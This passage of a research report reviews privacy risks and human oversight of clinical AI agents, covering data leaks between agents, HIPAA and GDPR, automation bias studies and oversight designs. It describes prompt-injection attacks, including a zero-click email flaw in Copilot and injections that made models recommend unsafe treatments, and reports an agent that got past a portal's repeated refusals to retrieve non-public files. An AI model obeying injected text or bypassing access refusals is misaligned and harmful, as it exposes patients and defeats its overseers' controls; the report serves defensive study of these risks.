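"Leak" is defined strictly here and can include a diagnosis moving between two programs on the same hospital server. No outsider has seen the diagnosis, but it is now in one more place that an outsider might reach. *Loose Lips* (2026) objects that AgentLeak measures whether somebody can extract data rather than whether cooperating agents overshare by accident. The objection is only partly fair, since about half of AgentLeak's runs involved no attack, and messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of those.

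However, the exact rate is uncertain. In a smaller test of four software frameworks without attacks, El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in 28% to 35% of messages between agents. They attribute the higher overall figure to attacks, but their own figure of 69.3% contradicts that explanation. Their finding that messages between agents leak more than final outputs is more reliable than the exact rates, because it held for all five models.

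### When an agent obeys what it reads

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it can mistake part of that material for an instruction. This mistake is called prompt injection. The potassium agent reads patients' messages, referral letters and scanned documents, many of them written by people outside the hospital.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used AI office assistant with access to a company's emails and files. A specially written email could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

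*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial language models. Prompt injections meant to make the models recommend unsafe treatments succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of trials with the most dangerous scenarios, such as recommending thalidomide during pregnancy. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that attacks meant to expose data succeeded in 79.9% of 1,983 tests.

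Both studies used models that are now outdated, and the medical one measured bad advice rather than stolen records. They are still good evidence that a hospital shouldn't rely on a model to ignore instructions hidden in a document. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines another threat, in which attackers target the extra training that adapts a general model to medicine.

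How much patient data an agent can expose depends on what it can access. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts worry an outsider could use an agent working under a physician's supervision to move between clinical systems. If the agent uses the physician's identity, the hospital's records might show only that the physician opened the charts.

### How HIPAA and the GDPR apply

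The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most health-care providers and insurers, along with companies that handle patient data for them. It has no rules specifically for agents, but *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) points out that its general security requirements still apply. A hospital must control who has access to patient data, record activity in its systems, protect the data from improper changes and secure it in transit.

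Agents can make it harder to comply with HIPAA. The law requires each user to have a unique identifier so that a hospital can trace who did what, but when an agent works under a doctor's login, its actions are hard to tell apart from the doctor's. HIPAA also requires a contract with any outside company that handles patient data for the hospital, and a tool that a department adopts without telling anyone is unlikely to be covered by one. Even an approved agent may involve a model provider, a software vendor and several connected applications, each of which may need to be covered by a contract.

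The "minimum necessary" standard is the hardest to apply to agents. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to limit the use of patient data to what a purpose requires. They usually do this by deciding in advance which staff roles need which records, but an agent chooses what to read as it works. AgentLeak, by El Yagoubi and colleagues, overstates the standard by treating it as a strict limit on everything that agents share internally. The standard requires only reasonable efforts, and it doesn't apply when a provider requests or receives records for treatment, so some of what the paper counts as a leak would probably be legal in an American hospital.

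The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. Organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes, use no more than they need, keep the data no longer than necessary and be able to demonstrate that they comply. They must also build these principles into their systems from the start. It is difficult to specify in advance which data an agent needs when its goal is as general as "follow up abnormal results". If the agent keeps a memory for use with future patients, it is also difficult to say when it no longer needs the data.

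Responsibility is also hard to assign. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing laws give duties to particular roles, which don't clearly fit an agent built from several companies' parts. If the potassium agent sends too much patient data to a scheduling agent, the hospital may be answerable for the exposure while a vendor holds the only log of it.

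### What each control fails to stop

#### Separate identities

A hospital can give each agent its own account instead of having it use a clinician's. Imprivata (2026) cites a recommendation from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, that every agent have a unique identity with documented capabilities and limits. The hospital can then see which charts the agent opened and shut off its account without locking out a doctor. A separate identity doesn't stop the agent from opening the wrong chart, but it makes the error easier to find afterwards.

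#### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The potassium agent could be allowed to read one patient's results, medications and recent notes, and to prepare an order but not send it. Least privilege is probably the most useful protection against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction still can't open records outside that access.

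The record system has to enforce limits on access, since an agent may not respect them on its own. Brinsa describes a case from June 2026 in which a government statistics portal in Australia repeatedly refused requests from an OpenAI research agent. The agent found another way in and retrieved files that weren't public, though officials said it didn't appear to have taken any personal data.

Even under strict access limits, an agent can see more patient data than it needs. A patient's recent notes might mention a past abortion or a drinking problem alongside information about their heart, and an agent allowed to read the notes sees all of it. Least privilege also doesn't control what the agent then writes in a message.

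#### Data minimisation

A program can partly close that gap by selecting the relevant facts and giving the model only those. For the potassium agent, it might pass on only the potassium and kidney results, the current drugs and the diagnosis of heart failure. Prakash and colleagues similarly propose limiting the patient data in an agent's memory.

A program that limits the data an agent receives may hold back something important. A filter that passes only structured results would remove a note that the patient has been vomiting for three days, even though that note could change how urgent her case appears. A hospital therefore has to test whether the agent's decisions get worse with less data. Minimisation also doesn't prevent the kind of disclosure that Yang and colleagues studied, where several harmless facts together reveal a sensitive one.

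#### De-identification

Hospitals can remove identifying details from a patient's record before sending it to an outside model. One HIPAA method removes 18 types of identifier, including names and all dates more precise than a year. Removing the dates would make the potassium record nearly useless, because the agent has to know that the 4.8 reading came three months before the 5.9.

A better design for an agent replaces the patient's name with a code and dates with intervals such as "three months earlier". A program inside the hospital keeps the key and restores the real details before an order or message goes out. This protects the patient reasonably well from the model provider. But free-text notes may still describe the patient well enough for someone to recognise them, and the final message can expose their real name if it goes to the wrong person. Under the GDPR, coded data remain personal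 data for the hospital because it has the key.

#### Local models

A hospital can avoid sending patient records to an outside model provider by running a model on its own computers, as a clinic could with the open model in Chanda and colleagues' study of physicians. The hospital then has to secure those computers itself, and it can't use most of the strongest models, which are available only through their developers' services. Running a model locally also doesn't prevent exposure through accounts with too much access, careless logging or misdirected messages.

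A hospital that trains the model further for its own work may also make it more likely to reveal private details. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that even harmless-looking training, for instance to make a model more helpful, can weaken its ability to tell when sharing a detail is inappropriate. In one of the paper's examples, a model brings up an inheritance dispute while helping with a visa application. A hospital should therefore repeat its privacy tests after any further training.

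#### Expiring access

Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider a "moat of credentials" that lets an agent do a task only for a specified time. The potassium agent's access to the patient's chart could end as soon as a clinician signs or rejects its orders. The Ontario case supports such a limit, because the physician's invitation was still active 15 months after his job ended.

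Setting an agent's access to expire limits how long a mistake can continue, but the agent can copy a whole chart in seconds, and cancelling its access doesn't delete the copy. Expiry rules also cover only access the hospital knows it has granted.

Prakash and colleagues combine expiring credentials with a registry of agents, limits on memory and several other controls. In their simulation, these controls reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance, but an organisation that stopped halfway through introducing them lost about 80% of the benefit. The researchers assumed all the event probabilities and detection rates, so these results don't show what would happen in a hospital.

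#### Filters on outgoing messages

A filter checks text before it reaches a patient or leaves the hospital. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that, in tasks without attacks, one such filter reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1%. Leaks in messages between agents and in shared memory stayed at 31%, because the filter did not check them. Telling the agents to protect privacy reduced leaks in final outputs to 19%, but internal leaks only to 29%.

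Filters differ greatly in what they recognise. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a search for fixed patterns, such as the format of an identity number, caught only 8% of leaks. Adding a search for names and similar details raised this to 18%. Most leaks were paraphrases, and also having language models read the text raised detection to 93%. That method wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, which could mean a lot of extra checking in a busy hospital.

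Filtering messages by their words alone is not enough to prevent breaches. The hospital also has to check the address, because a message such as "Your potassium is high, so we are lowering your spironolactone" is fine if it goes to the patient but a breach if it goes to her neighbour.

### Keeping a trace without keeping everything

Hospitals need detailed traces to find out why an agent harmed someone, but more detailed traces can expose more patient data. Under the GDPR, a full trace helps a hospital demonstrate that it complies but conflicts with the limits on keeping data. Jenkins and colleagues, who held a three-day workshop with 30 experts in March 2026, call this a paradox. They think engineering alone can't resolve it, because somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for accountability.

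Engineering can still make the choice easier. One suggestion is a layered audit trail. For the potassium agent, the first layer could record the time of each tool call, the model version, the type of data the agent read and who approved the order. Most reviewers would need only this layer. A second layer, with the actual results, notes and messages, could stay locked unless an investigator had a reason to open it.

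The trace could also refer to data instead of copying them. For example, it could record that the agent read version 14 of the medication list in the EHR, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. This works only if the EHR keeps version 14, and it doesn't help with text that exists nowhere else, such as the model's stated reasoning or a draft that a clinician rejected.

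Deciding how long to keep the second layer is harder. Jenkins and colleagues recommend different retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators may need, but a hospital often can't tell at the time which kind a record is. If the patient's heart failure worsens in the month after the dose change but she doesn't complain until the third month, a hospital that deletes full traces after 30 days will have lost the evidence.

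A hospital could keep full traces longer when an agent changes a treatment and delete them quickly when it only looks something up. This would protect privacy in most cases and preserve evidence about most harmful actions, but it would fail when the harm comes from the agent not acting. If the agent read an abnormal potassium of 6.4 and wrongly did nothing, the trace would look like a routine lookup and the hospital would delete it early. Keeping the full trace longer for every abnormal result would fix this, but the hospital would then store more data about the sickest patients.

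## Do clinicians who check AI output catch its mistakes?

The clinic relies on a doctor to notice the potassium agent's mistakes, whether she approves each order or reads the agent's log the next morning. In the two studies that measure this most directly, physicians caught about a third of the AI's mistakes. Many other studies show that clinicians do better with AI than without it. These findings are compatible, because a tool can improve a doctor's average performance even if she misses most of its errors.

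### Why people accept wrong output

Automation bias can lead a doctor to follow a wrong suggestion from software despite other evidence, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

Lack of time is one likely reason clinicians miss mistakes in AI output. A physician who spends two minutes on each of 60 AI-drafted messages needs two hours, and the clinic probably bought the software to save that time.

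Doctors can't check AI output just by reading it. A message telling a patient to take less spironolactone reads equally well whether or not the advice is right. To check it, the doctor has to open the chart, look at the patient's kidney function and current medication list, and decide what she would have done, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to do for her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

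*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for hospital leaders, argues that a clinician who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will review the next one less carefully than the first. A more accurate agent can still be safer overall. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and its reviewers become so used to good output that they miss 90% of the errors instead of 50%. The share of cases in which an error reaches the patient still falls, from 5% to 1.8%, but nearly all of the safety then comes from the agent and very little from the reviewers.

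Fluent text is a more speculative cause. Sánchez thinks confident, well-written output plausibly encourages automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. The problem may not be specific to AI. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Drafted messages with planted errors

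Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

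Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and on average a physician missed two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

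The study is small, and physicians might be more careful with real patients whom they know. All of them worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many similar mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. A tired doctor working without AI might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. On the other hand, physicians may be even less alert when using a product that makes errors less often in daily use. More than one draft in five in the study contained a significant error, yet the researchers suggest that the many good drafts dulled the physicians' attention.

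*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used AI drafts little and nearly always edited them before sending. Doctors in real clinics may therefore trust the drafts less than doctors in the simulation did. But the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so much of the editing could have been cutting, which doesn't require noticing a medical error.

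Careful editing also uses up the time that the drafts save. The review found inconsistent time savings, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can add to physicians' editing. A clinic that measures only how quickly doctors clear their messages could reward those who check the drafts least.

### Experiments with wrong advice

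In other experiments, researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice. Sánchez considers the one by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

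Experience helped, but even the experts misread most of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary screening, where software errs far less often than the study's 12 cases in 40 and a reading has consequences for a patient.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the other. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

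#### Agreement that isn't deference

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may have deferred to it or may have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to distinguish between these possibilities in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated possible diagnoses, but a computer randomly chose whether the doctor could see them.

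When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. Much of what looks like blind trust was therefore doctors making the same mistake as the assistant on their own. The gap of 17 percentage points suggests some overreliance, but with so few doctors it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Clinicians also differ in how much they rely on AI advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice when classifying images. Specialists doing a familiar visual task can compare the advice with what they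 see, which is harder for someone reading a short description of a patient.

#### Errors of omission

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's national health services examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The result suggests that readers treat the absence of a prompt as evidence that there is no cancer, although the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

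Clinicians also may not learn an AI's weak points as they use it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Both groups were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this from seeing how each patient responded.

### How many of CORA's mistakes did physicians catch?

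The experiment by Chanda and colleagues, in which physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing CORA's answers, gives another measure of checking. The following breakdown of the 736 decisions comes from the published counts, partly by subtraction:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
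| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those (34%). Physicians caught a similar share of errors, a third, in the message study, although the tasks were very different.

All 31 of those answers came from physicians who were already right before they saw CORA's answer. In the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA started out wrong, no physician reached the right answer by examining CORA's sources. Checking helped physicians keep right answers they already had, but they still gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. A doctor who opens a finished draft before thinking about the case has no earlier answer to keep.

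CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but finished with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. They would have reached 94% if they had always chosen correctly between their own first answer and CORA's, but they couldn't reliably tell which answer to trust.

The same arithmetic applies to any reviewer. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor corrects five of its ten mistakes. If she also wrongly overrules five of the 90 correct answers, her review brings no net gain. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. These results don't show that clinics would do better without the doctor, however, because a multiple-choice question leaves out much of what a doctor can contribute, such as examining patients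 or asking how they feel.

### Where clinicians do better with AI

The best evidence of benefit comes from screening. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers appearing between screening rounds didn't increase, which would have been a sign that readers were missing them; there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

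AI also helps during colonoscopy by marking possible polyps on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer, but both involved real patients and were much larger than the experiments on wrong advice.

Results are more mixed when doctors have to work out a diagnosis from a complicated history. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, and gave a randomly chosen half access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians gained so little because some wrote poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

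Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a follow-up in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again, clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

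Cusacovich and colleagues found a benefit too. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations when the doctor could see the AI's suggestions, and in 62.3% when they couldn't. However, the doctors without AI weren't allowed to look anything up, which favored the software. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes it.

#### What might explain the difference

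Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A box around a possible polyp tells the doctor where to look, and she can judge the spot in a second or two, but verifying a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. This would also explain why mammography appears among both the favorable and the unfavorable results. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw a suggested classification of the whole mammogram, which is already a conclusion. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the eye-tracking study found harm from software that only pointed at suspicious areas.

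It also doesn't easily explain the large Nairobi study, in which clinicians at Penda Health made fewer errors with an advisory tool, since primary care isn't a narrow visual task. But in that study the software checked the clinicians. A false alarm made them take a second look, and if they ignored the software, patients got the care they would have got without it. When the software drafts a message, a clinician who just clicks "send" passes on any error in it.

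Who does the checking therefore seems important but probably not decisive, because Everett and colleagues found that AI helped in either order. The user's knowledge also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. So the physicians AI could help most were probably also the least able to tell when it was wrong.

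None of these successes shows that clinicians catch AI errors. The Kenyan study and MASAI both measured whether care improved overall, which is what patients should care about most when software gives advice. A hospital that plans to let software prepare orders also needs to know how many of the wrong orders its doctors would stop.

### Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

If physicians catch AI errors mainly by already knowing the answer, they would catch fewer if they lost skill. The main evidence of such a loss is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises in detail. It covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four endoscopy centres in Poland, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after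 (145 of 648).

The 19 doctors were experienced, and finding fewer adenomas matters to patients. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed. The size of the fall is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

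Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have got used to software highlighting polyps and searched less actively when it was off. That habit could reverse within days, while a lost ability might take months to rebuild. Three months of data can't show which happened, and Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling from AI.

The study is a good reason to measure how clinicians perform without AI, but it doesn't justify keeping AI out of colonoscopy, since doctors found many more adenomas with it in the randomised trials. With agents, the greater concern is trainees. The Polish doctors had years of practice before the software arrived, whereas a trainee who has only ever approved an agent's potassium orders may never learn to judge them. The study can't show whether this happens.

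### What hospitals watch after launch

Even a careful reviewer can't see some failures, because she sees one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's model for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company evaluated it. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor would have noticed many of the false alarms, but she could not count the patients for whom no alert appeared.

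Software can also behave differently when its surroundings change. Xu, Ko and Kvedar report that the same model's alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of their first COVID-19 case. Someone has to monitor the total number of alerts to notice such a rise.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the software after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't check how they chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal oversight.

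Yesil's claim that oversight "vanishes" at launch goes further than this finding supports, since a paper about building and testing a model may not describe what the hospital did a year later. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of those didn't continuously check whether its performance was drifting. The two findings could both be right, because a data team can monitor AI without clinicians having a way to report problems.

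*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes two NHS deployments in more detail. Recurring problems included unclear procedures for when a clinician disagreed with the AI and few preset criteria for when to stop using it. Data protection and purchasing paperwork was more complete than staff preparation. Two deployments can't represent a whole health service, but this pattern would leave a nurse who spots an error unsure whom to tell.

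### From advice and drafts to actions

None of the error-detection experiments above tested clinicians supervising an agent that placed orders itself. How well the results apply to such agents depends on what the clinician has to check and when.

Biro and colleagues' study applies almost directly to the potassium agent's message to the patient. A draft that waits for a physician to click "send" is already at A2. If physicians missed two thirds of the errors in single messages, a clinic shouldn't assume they would catch most errors in an agent's messages.

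An order may be easier to check than a message in some ways, because it has a drug, a dose and a date, and software can display the latest kidney function beside it. But an agent often presents several linked actions together, each the result of earlier steps that the clinician hasn't seen. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that a short summary can hide the step where the decisive action occurred. The experiments on single diagnoses may therefore underestimate how hard a long task is to check, though nobody has measured by how much.

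The evidence applies least well at A3, where the agent acts without case-by-case approval. The clinician reviews the action afterwards, if at all, when catching a mistake may no longer prevent the harm. An agent is also harder to supervise when clinicians don't know what it can do. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes clinicians discovering that an agent has sent a message or updated a list without their direction.

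Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, most of them from outside medicine. Tool use was clearly visible in 40 and records of the agent's actions were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear at what point a person or a rule could stop the agent. Developers may have controls that they don't describe in public, so these counts are better evidence of what a buyer can find out than of how safe the products are.

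The eye-tracking result may be the most relevant to agents that select which results a doctor sees. If the potassium agent wrongly files a reading of 6.4 as normal, the doctor has no order to approve and no draft to correct. The breast-screening readers missed the cancers that the AI had missed, even though they had every image in front of them. A doctor who sees only the cases an agent passes on would have no chance to catch the ones it wrongly holds back.

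Approval rates won't reveal these problems. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that when clinicians almost never overrule an agent, the agent may be very accurate or the clinicians may have stopped checking. Biro and colleagues could tell the difference only because they knew which four drafts were wrong.

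## How can human oversight of clinical agents be arranged?

Physicians who review AI output miss many of its mistakes, so a hospital can't make an agent safe just by adding an approval button. It also has to decide which actions people check, when they check them and what happens when they find an error. Hospitals should probably combine the designs below, because they fail in different ways.

### Approving every action

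At level A2, each order or message waits until a clinician accepts, edits or rejects it. This lets her stop wrong actions before they reach the patient, but how many she catches depends on how carefully she reviews them. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that draft legislation in Utah would define meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A doctor who approves 40 waiting orders at once would probably not meet that definition.

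Even careful approval can miss a problem caused by several actions in combination. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a patient on warfarin who is travelling when a clotting test is due. An agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the task. A clinician could reasonably approve each of these steps. But if the closed task held the only reminder, nobody is now responsible for ensuring the test happens.

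Liu and Liu propose a ledger of obligations that lists what still has to happen, when it is due and who is responsible. In the potassium example, the repeat test would stay on the ledger after it was ordered, until a result came back for the right patient and somebody reviewed it.

### Delayed sign-off

A clinic can also let the agent talk to the patient alone and have a physician check its conclusions before the patient gets any advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with guardrailed AMIE, a restricted version of Google's AMIE.

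The system takes a history by text chat but must not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A separate AI component checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the chat, the system writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees both beside the full transcript in a "clinician cockpit", edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She doesn't have to be present during the chat, so she can review cases when she has time.

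In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran once with the AI, once with an early-career primary care physician and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians were also not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and a third group of physicians rated the results.

The reviewing physicians accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. Raters judged overall quality favourably in 68.3% of the AI's cases, compared with 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35.0% for the early-career physicians. These clinicians had no training in taking a history without giving advice,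 so the comparison probably favours the AI.

The study gives no evidence, however, that physicians' sign-off improved the AI's diagnoses overall. The published percentages imply that the physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. Raters approved of the physician's final decision in only half of the AI's cases, and their usual complaint was that the physician hadn't edited the note appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that physicians and raters had different ideas of a good note, so some of the 13 changes for the worse may be matters of taste. The physicians did consistently correct details that the AI had invented or recalled incorrectly.

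A reviewer also can't see the answers to questions the agent failed to ask. Guardrailed AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, more than either group of clinicians did. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate care.

Delayed sign-off would suit the potassium agent's dose change. The agent could ask the patient how she feels and whether she takes potassium supplements, and a doctor could decide on the dose that afternoon. But if she mentioned palpitations, a doctor would have to review her case before the others in the queue.

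### Live monitoring

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* later tested AMIE with real patients and closer supervision. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched each chat on a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to step in if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the chat caused serious distress, they saw potential for clinical harm or the patient asked to stop. They never had to stop a chat for any of these reasons. After each chat, the physician stayed on the call to correct any errors.

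Zero stops in 100 chats is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Every chat occupied a physician, so this kind of monitoring is better suited to testing an agent than to saving time.

Vedadi and colleagues describe a less demanding version at Alan, a telehealth company, where a general practitioner must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit replies or take over the conversation, but a patient might act on a wrong reply before the doctor reviews it.

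A person can monitor a conversation because they can read about as fast as the patient types. The potassium agent could place an order, change a dose and send a message within seconds, so an observer would see a mistake only after it had taken effect. A hospital could hold each dose change for 30 minutes to give a pharmacist time to cancel it. But if the pharmacist was busy, the change would go through, and the record might suggest that somebody had checked it.

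### Escalation under uncertainty

An agent can handle routine cases alone and hand the rest to a person. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes that AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the others. The trigger for escalation can be either a fixed rule, such as a potassium level of 6.0 mmol/L or more, or a low confidence score from the model.

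Dinc and Ardic suggest using confidence thresholds for diagnoses. For their hypothetical warfarin agent, they warn that too many alerts would tire staff and that badly set thresholds could let critical changes go unnoticed. There is little guidance on where to set these thresholds. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists unclear autonomy thresholds and escalation rules among the gaps in current governance.

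Fixed rules seem more trustworthy than confidence scores because a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, as it was for AMIE in the Boston study. An agent reading an outdated medication list may have no reason to lower its confidence, but a simple program can check the list's date.

Liu and Liu go further and treat an agent's own requests for help as only an additional signal. They propose a separate supervisory service, controlled by the health system, that compares laboratory results, deadlines and messages with the ledger of obligations and can raise an alarm even when the agent does nothing. If the potassium agent wrongly filed a reading of 6.4 as normal, a rule outside the agent could still page the doctor on call.

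A clinician also has to take over the case. Liu and Liu argue that the clinician should confirm what has happened so far and accept responsibility for what comes next, rather than just acknowledge an alert. If acknowledgement were enough, a doctor might dismiss the alert between two appointments while the system recorded the case as handed over.

### Sampled audit

Auditors can let an agent act freely and later check a random share of its work, as Utah plans to do in the last phase of its prescription pilot. This takes little effort but catches very few individual mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and gets 8 wrong. Auditors who checked 20 random actions a day would find an error about every two or three days, even if they recognised every one they saw.

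Audits are better for measuring how often an agent errs, but they can be slow to detect a change. If auditors checked 100 cases in a five-day week and the agent's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, they would expect to find four errors a week instead of two. But they would find four or more in about one week in seven even if the rate had stayed at 2%. After 20 working days they would expect 16 errors instead of 8, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. By then the agent would have made 160 extra mistakes across all its cases, including those not audited.

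A hospital can make better use of its reviewers' hours by checking a larger share of risky actions, for instance half of all dose changes and 2% of repeat tests. It could also test its reviewers by planting errors in the approval queue, as Biro and colleagues did in their experiment, as long as software blocked any planted order that a doctor approved.

### A second AI as supervisor

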